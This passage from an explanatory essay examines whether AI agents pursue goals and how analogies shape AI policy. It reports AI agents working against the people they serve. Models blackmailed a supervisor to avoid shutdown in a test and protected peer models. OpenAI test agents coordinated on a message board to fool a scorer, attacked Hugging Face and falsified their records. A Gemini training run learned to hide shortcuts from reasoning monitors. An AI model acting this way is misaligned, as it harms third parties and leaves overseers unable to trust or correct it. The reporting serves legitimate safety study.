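In another test from 2025, Anthropic gave models access to the emails of an invented company. A model could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96% of the time. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme version, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

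The scenario was contrived, as critics said. The researchers had left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and had placed the affair where it would obviously seem important. We can't infer from the 96% blackmail rate in that setting how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the model was not simply playing along with a fictional scenario, since it would then probably have blackmailed more often when it said it was being tested. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not control which runs led to which conclusion, but it gives a reason to suspect that models behave better in tests they recognise than they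 would elsewhere.

Anthropic has since trained this behaviour away. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes blackmail as one of several problems that surfaced while the company was training the Claude 4 models. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test. The training used fictional stories about AI systems that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Examples of good behaviour worked better when they included good reasons for it.

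People who think AI can be adjusted repeatedly would predict this kind of correction. But full marks on a well-known test are less informative about situations nobody has tested yet. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found four further kinds of failure in advanced models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study in which models also acted to keep other models from being shut down, which the researchers call "peer preservation". They did so more often when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. The drive for self-preservation that people read into the 2025 tests can't fully explain this behavior, because these models were protecting others. The researchers suggested that models might be copying the way people protect one another, or might have a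 general aversion to harming other agents.

### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a string of characters, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in July 2026, and each was supposed to work alone. Unknown to the test's makers, some tasks were impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in.

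The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. They found that the trouble usually began with agents that had impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, these agents noticed signs of other agents. One of them set up a message board, and about 1,200 agents used it to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files.

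According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the agents found a way within four hours to produce the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the automatic scorer did not check how a flag was obtained. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected such a check, so they spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. They also warned newcomers not to look at the flags in case this disqualified them.

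A wall affects a shell only when the shell hits it, but these agents changed their behaviour because of an obstacle that didn't exist. They acted on what they expected the scorer to do, so they were planning around an obstacle, not just reacting to one.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. The agents were looking there for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's investigators had concluded that the agents were seeking the answers, but METR found that learning how to fool the scorer seemed to matter more, since many agents had already decided that their tasks had no proper answer.

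About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful to the whole group and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Some agents gave up their chance of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably end their runs but would show the others how the scorer behaved. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the founder of the board, as its budget ran down, handed its work to a newer agent that had the same task and more budget left. The newer agent later directed much of the cheating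 research.

The agents also reacted to oversight. In at least 20% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR sampled, the agent wrote that it was interested in altering the record of what it had done. In about 7%, it falsified some of the record, although the falsifications the investigators noticed were small, easily spotted trials. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a falsified record also misleads any person who reads it.

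The agents were persistent, inventive and well organised, but they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended. Many of their runs had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the published version, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where it noted otherwise. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had produced roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. They could not run the main model involved, an internal model, so they could not test what the agents would have done in other circumstances. They also did not cover earlier events in training,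 where, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

### What a projectile could have done

Some features of the break-in fit the comparison with a projectile quite well. Others fit a homing torpedo but not a shell, and several fit neither.

| What happened in July 2026 | Shell | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander suffered harm without any malice towards it | Could happen | Could happen |
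| A mistake in the set-up sent things the wrong way | Could happen | Could happen |
| Pursuit of the wrong target continued after disturbances | No | Could happen |
| New methods replaced those that had failed | No | No |
| Wrong expectations about a future check changed the course | No | No |
| Separate units found each other and divided up the work | No | Only if someone had designed them to |
| Some units falsified the record of their own actions | No | No |

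Sacrificing a run loosely resembles firing a ranging shot, which a gun crew doesn't expect to hit anything but uses to correct the next one. With a ranging shot, people decide to fire and learn from where the shell lands. At OpenAI, the agents themselves decided to sacrifice their runs, and what they learned helped them get past the test people had set.

Because the agents could communicate, the effects of a fault in the launch could also compound. Once one agent had found a way to attack Hugging Face, hundreds of others could build on it within hours. If 700 guns have the same bent sights, their shells all land to the same side, but each does its own damage without helping the next get through a wall. A crowd or a criminal gang is a better comparison, though these agents had no history together and most had known of each other for only a few days.

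### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Developers correct a model mainly by training it, which can change both what the model does and how much they can see. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, often with another model's help, partly to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't achieve what they wanted.

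*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words to do with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

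If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left 11 unmentioned, and the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, it would take 126 by the end and leave 46 unmentioned. Someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, when the number of shortcuts had grown by about a quarter and the number left unmentioned had about quadrupled.

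Suppose a shortcut adds 5 points to a model's score, and the penalty takes away 8 if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut. An honest attempt gains nothing extra, an open shortcut loses 3 points overall, and a silent one gains 5. Training therefore favours the silent shortcut, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything or know that anyone is reading its reasoning. If the penalty instead applied when the shortcut was found in the finished solution, a silent shortcut would also lose 3 points, and the honest attempt would score highest.

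In the Gemini run, the penalty affected the evidence that the developers needed for their next correction. This doesn't happen in gunnery. When a gunner sees a shell land 20 m too far, reduces the charge and fires again, the crater still shows where the shell landed. The gunner can misjudge the distance, but correcting the shot doesn't make it harder to see where the shell lands. For gunnery to go wrong in the same way, reducing the charge would have to move the crater closer to the target while the shell kept landing 20 m too far.

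The run was small and was not part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough if models can choose what their reasoning reveals. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling the content of its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

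More encouragingly, Dragan and Popa also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage its safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These findings are compatible, because developers can lose track of what a model is doing even if it never interferes with their monitoring. The absence of sabotage is good evidence about the situations tested, but how far it extends to other situations depends on whether the model could tell it was being tested, a doubt that also arose in the blackmail study.

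### Measuring goal pursuit directly

Shutdown tests and break-ins are dramatic examples of goal pursuit, but a more systematic way to study it is to measure how much of its ability a model puts into a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a given goal. This definition is about effort rather than success, so a weak chess player who thinks hard about every move is more goal-directed than a grandmaster who plays carelessly, even if the grandmaster wins.

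They first measured how well a model performed each part of a task on its own, and from this worked out how well it should be able to do the whole. Roughly, then,

goal-directedness = (actual result − result of acting at random) / (result the model is capable of − result of acting at random)

If acting at random would score 10 on a task, and a model's performance on the separate parts implies that it could score 90 on the whole, then an actual score of 58 gives it a goal-directedness of (58 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.6. A model that made full use of its abilities would have a goal-directedness of 1.

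Everitt and colleagues tried this on four main tasks with models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, so they did worse on the combined task than their separate abilities allowed. This suggests that the models of early 2025 were not generally relentless in pursuing goals, at least on tasks like these. However, the researchers measured only how the models pursued a goal they were given, and a model could put little effort into that goal because it was pursuing another one.

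Another weakness of such measurements is that behaviour alone can't easily distinguish an agent that isn't pursuing a goal from one that is pursuing it badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore combined standard tests of ability with changes to the agent's surroundings and readings of the model's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left a task equally difficult, and with tasks in which it had to reach an intermediate goal first. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant things that looked like goals could influence it. The internal readings came from probes, which are simple programs trained to detect information in a model's activity. They were used to test whether that activity contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned.

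This improves the method, but the 2025 scores are out of date because they are for models more than a year older than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The 2026 study examined only one agent. OpenAI called the main model in the attack the "highly-persistent internal model", which suggests that half-hearted effort was no longer a problem.

### Obedience, role-play, test-taking or a lasting goal

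Instruction-following explains the shutdown tests best. The models had conflicting orders, and resistance almost disappeared when somebody made clear which order took priority. Instruction-following explains much less about the Hugging Face case, where agents wrote that attacking another company was outside the task OpenAI had given them, then went ahead. Clearer instructions might have stopped some of them, but the attack did not result from confusion about what OpenAI had asked for.

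The blackmail test looks more like role-play, in which a model extends a plot, as Archer and Suhendra put it. Stories about well-behaved AI helped to stop Claude from blackmailing, which fits this explanation, since other stories might have helped to teach it to blackmail. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has designed two tests that could show how much a model's behaviour depends on continuing what has already begun. In one, a model works on safety research without being prompted to do damage. In the other, the record of its earlier reasoning and actions already contains the start of an attempt at sabotage, and the researchers watch whether it carries on. A model that never started sabotage in the first test but often continued it in the second would be extending a plot.

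Role-play is a less convincing explanation of the Hugging Face case, because nobody had given the agents a dramatic scenario to act out. They started with dull technical tasks on real computers. The excited messages and appeals for volunteers on the board may have drawn later agents into a story, but they don't explain why the first agents looked for a way to cheat.

Learned test-taking does explain it. Training repeatedly rewards models for high scores, so they may learn to look for whatever produces one, even when they can't get it honestly. The agents' intense focus on the scorer and the Gemini run both fit this explanation. This behaviour is also common. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in every one of its tests of models' cyber capabilities. In September, it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the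 company's earlier models had.

Even a model that aims only to pass tests can affect people outside them, so this explanation is less comforting than some people find it. Hugging Face was not part of the test, but it had useful information, and the model used the company to get a better score. Ordinary work has scores too, such as a programmer's automatic checks or a salesperson's monthly target, so similar behavior could occur there.

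The evidence for lasting goals is the weakest. If the models had wanted to survive in general, they should have resisted shutdown after finishing their mathematics, but they didn't. The strongest evidence for lasting goals is that the cheating project at OpenAI continued after the agent that started it had ended, and that some agents put the group's success above their own. This shows that a goal can last longer than a single run if agents can pass it on, but not that it would have lasted beyond the test, since the successor had the same task and the same reason to want it scored as a pass.

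Researchers could adapt the experiment with the mouse on the ice to find out what the agents were after. They could convince similar agents that nobody would score their work, then see whether the agents stopped looking for ways around the scorer. If they stopped, they had been after the score. If they kept gathering access and recruiting others, they were pursuing something else. This experiment would be hard to run on the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI has made that model unavailable even to its own researchers.

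## What comparisons do to argument and policy

Researchers don't need to call an agent a rocket or a pursuer to find out what it does when someone blocks its way. Some people want the whole debate about AI to avoid such comparisons, because they think comparisons persuade people of things that nobody has shown. Their objection is partly about logic and partly about psychology, and experiments can test the psychological claim.

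### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) complained that people who warn about AI often choose a comparison for the image it evokes. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, had compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming at first but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee illustrates how a creature might turn on the people who raised it, but not that it shows AI is likely to do so.

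Comparing AI to a dog or a wild ape doesn't settle how likely people are to lose control of it. Training is more like breeding dogs than adopting a wild ape, in that developers select for behaviour they like, as people have bred dogs for friendliness over thousands of years. But people have domesticated only a few species, and no dog is cleverer than its owner. The important question is whether selecting for good behaviour still works on something more capable than the people doing the selecting, and dog breeding provides no evidence about that.

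Barnett doesn't object to comparisons that explain a new idea or convey how somebody pictures the future. He also allows them as evidence if people collect every relevant case, including those that don't suit them, and work out how often things went wrong. Suppose that 20 past technologies resembled AI in the ways that matter and two of them escaped their makers' control. From the full list, people would estimate a risk of 10%. Someone could make disaster sound certain by mentioning only those two, or impossible by mentioning only some of the others. In practice, people would also disagree about which technologies belong on the list.

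David Manheim replied that the AI systems in dispute don't exist yet, so nobody can examine them directly. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but Manheim thought this relied on intuition as much as an analogy does, with the reasoning harder to see. Barnett's picture of AIs "born directly into our society" sounds rather like children, though he labelled it as a picture and not an argument. Extrapolation has an advantage when it starts from measurements, because later measurements can prove it wrong, but Barnett's post didn't give any.

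Another reader, Chris Leong, argued that most people need something concrete. He suggested offering two comparisons and explaining where AI lies between them. A shell and a homing torpedo could be one such pair. RobertM added that comparisons can quickly reveal where two people disagree. If one person compares training to firing a musket and another compares it to steering a plane, they probably disagree about how much developers can correct. They can then look for evidence about correction instead of debating the comparisons.

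### Metaphors in law and policy

Lawyers would find it hard to give up comparisons, because courts often decide a new kind of case by likening it to an old one. In LawAI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which metaphors can influence what happens to a technology. Metaphors can affect what people invent, how researchers study the technology's effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers understand those problems, and how legislators and judges respond.

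One of Maas's examples is cybernetics. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked the field as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with rather than machines that might think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

The US armed forces treated the internet as "cyberspace", another domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas says this expanded their role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In recent copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders of the technology instead compare a generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, and taking measurements might not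 infringe copyright.

Maas also lists 55 ways of describing AI and what each emphasises to policymakers. Calling AI a "black box", for instance, draws attention to how little people understand about how it works, but can hide the decisions of the people who built it. The list includes "weapon" but not rockets, bullets or asteroids, and Maas doesn't claim it is complete.

These cases show that certain words and policies went together, but not that the words made the difference. The American armed forces had reasons to want a larger role in computer security whatever anyone called the internet, and the Soviet attack on cybernetics was part of a wider anti-American campaign. Maas writes that a metaphor can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true of a label, but whether an image generator stores compressed copies is a question of fact.

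### Crime as a beast, crime as a virus

Experimenters can isolate a word's effect by changing only that word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, but both groups saw the same statistics. In the first three experiments, people wrote down what the city should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and social reform. In the last two, people chose an issue to investigate further.

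| Where the word appeared | Share favouring enforcement, "beast" | Share favouring enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, with matching verbs such as "preying" or "infecting" | 74% | 56% |
| At the start, as a single word | 71% | 54% |
| In a separate vocabulary task before the report | 64% | 65% |
| At the start, with a choice of what to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| At the end, with the same choice | 31% | 36% |

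In the third experiment, just having the word in mind made no difference, so the word apparently had to describe crime. It also had to come early, perhaps because it changed how people understood what they read next. In the first experiment, only 3% of people identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the report. Most chose the statistics, which were the same for everyone.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the effect. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two of their four experiments they asked for people's views beforehand. Everyone ranked five measures against crime. The first three experiments had only about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Enforcement was the first choice of 53% of those who read "beast", 55% of those who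 read "virus" and 56% of those who read "problem".

Reading about crime shifted people toward enforcement, whichever word they saw. On a scale from 0 (both top choices were reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the first experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second. The researchers detected no additional effect from the metaphor.

The two teams' different ways of asking for answers can't be the whole explanation, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky also found an effect in 2013 with the same list of five measures. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) reported that opinion about crime had shifted overall and that the metaphors still had an influence. The effect may therefore depend on the audience and on what people already think. Even in the first experiment, where the effect was large, most people in both groups wanted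 enforcement. It would be rash to assume that a single comparison can turn the public for or against AI.

### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like". They recruited 12,933 people between May 2023 and August 2024 and kept 11,790 answers. A program grouped answers with similar meanings, and the researchers merged these groups by hand into 20. The most common were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Fifty-seven people (0.5%) compared AI to a thief, and none of the 20 groups was a projectile.

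The researchers also scored each answer automatically. To measure how human-like an answer made AI sound, for instance, they used a language model to judge whether "he" or "she" fitted the sentence better than "it". Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI and the date explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. But people who already trust AI may be more likely to call it a friend, so this doesn't show that the word "friend" creates trust.

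None of the experiments described here tests how reading a comparison between AI and a rocket, a bullet or an asteroid affects people. Researchers could easily test this by giving people accounts of the Hugging Face attack that differ only in whether they call the agents unsteered rockets, pursuers or software, then asking what the government should do. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, so a similar test would need about as many.

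People may easily come to picture AI as a pursuer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched simple shapes move around and saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. If people see pursuit in moving shapes, their impression that an AI system is pursuing a goal isn't good evidence that it is. Comparing AI to a projectile might correct this habit, but it could also make people overlook goal pursuit that tests have found.

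### An asteroid due in 2069

The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Stuart Russell (2019) replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He argued that the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem arrives, and nobody knows in advance how long they will take.

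Deflecting an asteroid is also easier if it starts early, as with correcting a Moon rocket's course. If we ignore gravity, shifting the asteroid's path by the Earth's radius takes a velocity change of about 20 cm/s a year before impact, but only about 2 cm/s ten years before.

Tegmark extended the comparison in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), named after a film in which politicians and the media ignore an approaching comet. He asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, then cited a survey in which half of AI researchers said the same of AI. He presented common objections to worrying about AI as things an asteroid denier might say, such as "It won't hit us for a long time". One admirer, in *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, called it a favourite piece to send to newcomers and expected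 critics to struggle to find a comparison to match it. The admirer was praising the article's power to persuade, which Barnett distrusts.

Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, as they did for YR4, but nobody can do this for AI. The survey Tegmark cited, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2022, included two similar questions about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the question mentioned advances in AI in general, and 10% when it mentioned people's inability to control advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests the numbers are rough impressions.

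AI also differs from an asteroid in that people are building it and can choose to pause. Tegmark wanted companies to pause the training of models larger than GPT-4 for six months. At the end of the essay he describes humanity as racing towards a cliff with time left to slow down. This comparison fits his proposal much better because it puts people in control of their speed.

An asteroid also doesn't react to people's defences. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Other asteroids may be made of different material, but none can recognise a test and change its behaviour in response, as an AI might.

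Sceptics object that an astronomer reports an observation, whereas people who warn about AI report a forecast. Tegmark himself said in an interview with Pogue (2015), *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that the things people worried about did not exist and might be 20, 50 or 100 years away. Forecasts are also easier to slant. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, treated "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the experts saw no threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected that the same answers would have supported the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

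The objection is weaker than it was in 2015, because AI agents have now been observed escaping from a test and attacking another company. It is still a forecast that future systems will try, and be able, to defeat people who are working hard to stop them.

An uncertain date is a poor reason to wait. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years, and that preparing for it takes ten. If people start now, there is a 20% chance that it arrives before they are ready. If they wait five years, the chance is 30%. By contrast, if an asteroid were due in exactly 50 years and a defence were known to take ten, waiting five years would do no harm. The sceptics have a stronger argument when they say we can't tell what to prepare for. MIRI's early mathematics, for example, was mostly about systems with explicitly written goals, but companies then built a different kind.

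### From picture to remedy

Many comparisons lead to a proposal about what to do. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives the example of an argument that AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes. This argument works only if AI shares the features that make regulating cigarettes a good idea. Even then, we would still have to work out which rules to copy, because a health warning that may deter a smoker won't keep an AI agent out of somebody else's computers.

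A comparison can also suggest protections that don't exist. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that countries have mandatory systems for reporting diseases and clear standards for handling dangerous germs. People who liken AI to a virus may assume that similar institutions oversee AI.

To check whether a remedy depends on its picture, one can leave out the picture and see what reason remains.

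| Picture | Remedy it favours | A reason that doesn't need the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered rocket | More research on steering | Developers can't reliably choose what a model will pursue |
| Stray bullet | Making companies pay for harm | Companies take more care when carelessness costs them money |
| Approaching asteroid | Joint defence by many countries | The harm could cross borders |
| Pursuer | Containment and limits on building | Agents have got round barriers, and nobody has to contain a model that doesn't exist |

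Each remedy can be defended without the comparison, but the reasons for it are more modest than the comparison suggests. Comparing AI to an unsteered rocket makes steering look like the only thing worth funding. If we say instead that developers can't reliably choose a model's aims, we still have to ask whether more research would change that, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, as Nielsen thinks it would.

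Comparing uncontrolled AI to a bullet suggests harm small enough for somebody to pay for. But suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $20 billion on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. Liability therefore works best for smaller accidents, and governments would need rules that apply in advance for the largest ones.

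Countries facing an asteroid would all want it to miss, and would mainly argue about who pays. With AI, a government may want everyone else to stop while its own companies carry on. Tegmark mocks this attitude as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first", but mocking it doesn't remove the incentive. Unlike an agreement on asteroids, an agreement on AI would need some way to check that nobody was secretly training a forbidden model.

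Comparing AI to a pursuer, such as a wolf at the door, supports the most drastic remedy, and this is where the comparison affects the argument most. Someone threatened by a wolf has no reason to consider what good it might do. But AI systems do useful work for many people, so anyone who wants to limit what companies may build has to weigh the danger avoided against the benefits lost or delayed. The case for a limit can still be strong, particularly for systems that nobody knows how to contain. But it has to rest on estimates of how likely containment is to fail and how bad a failure would be, which the comparison doesn't provide.
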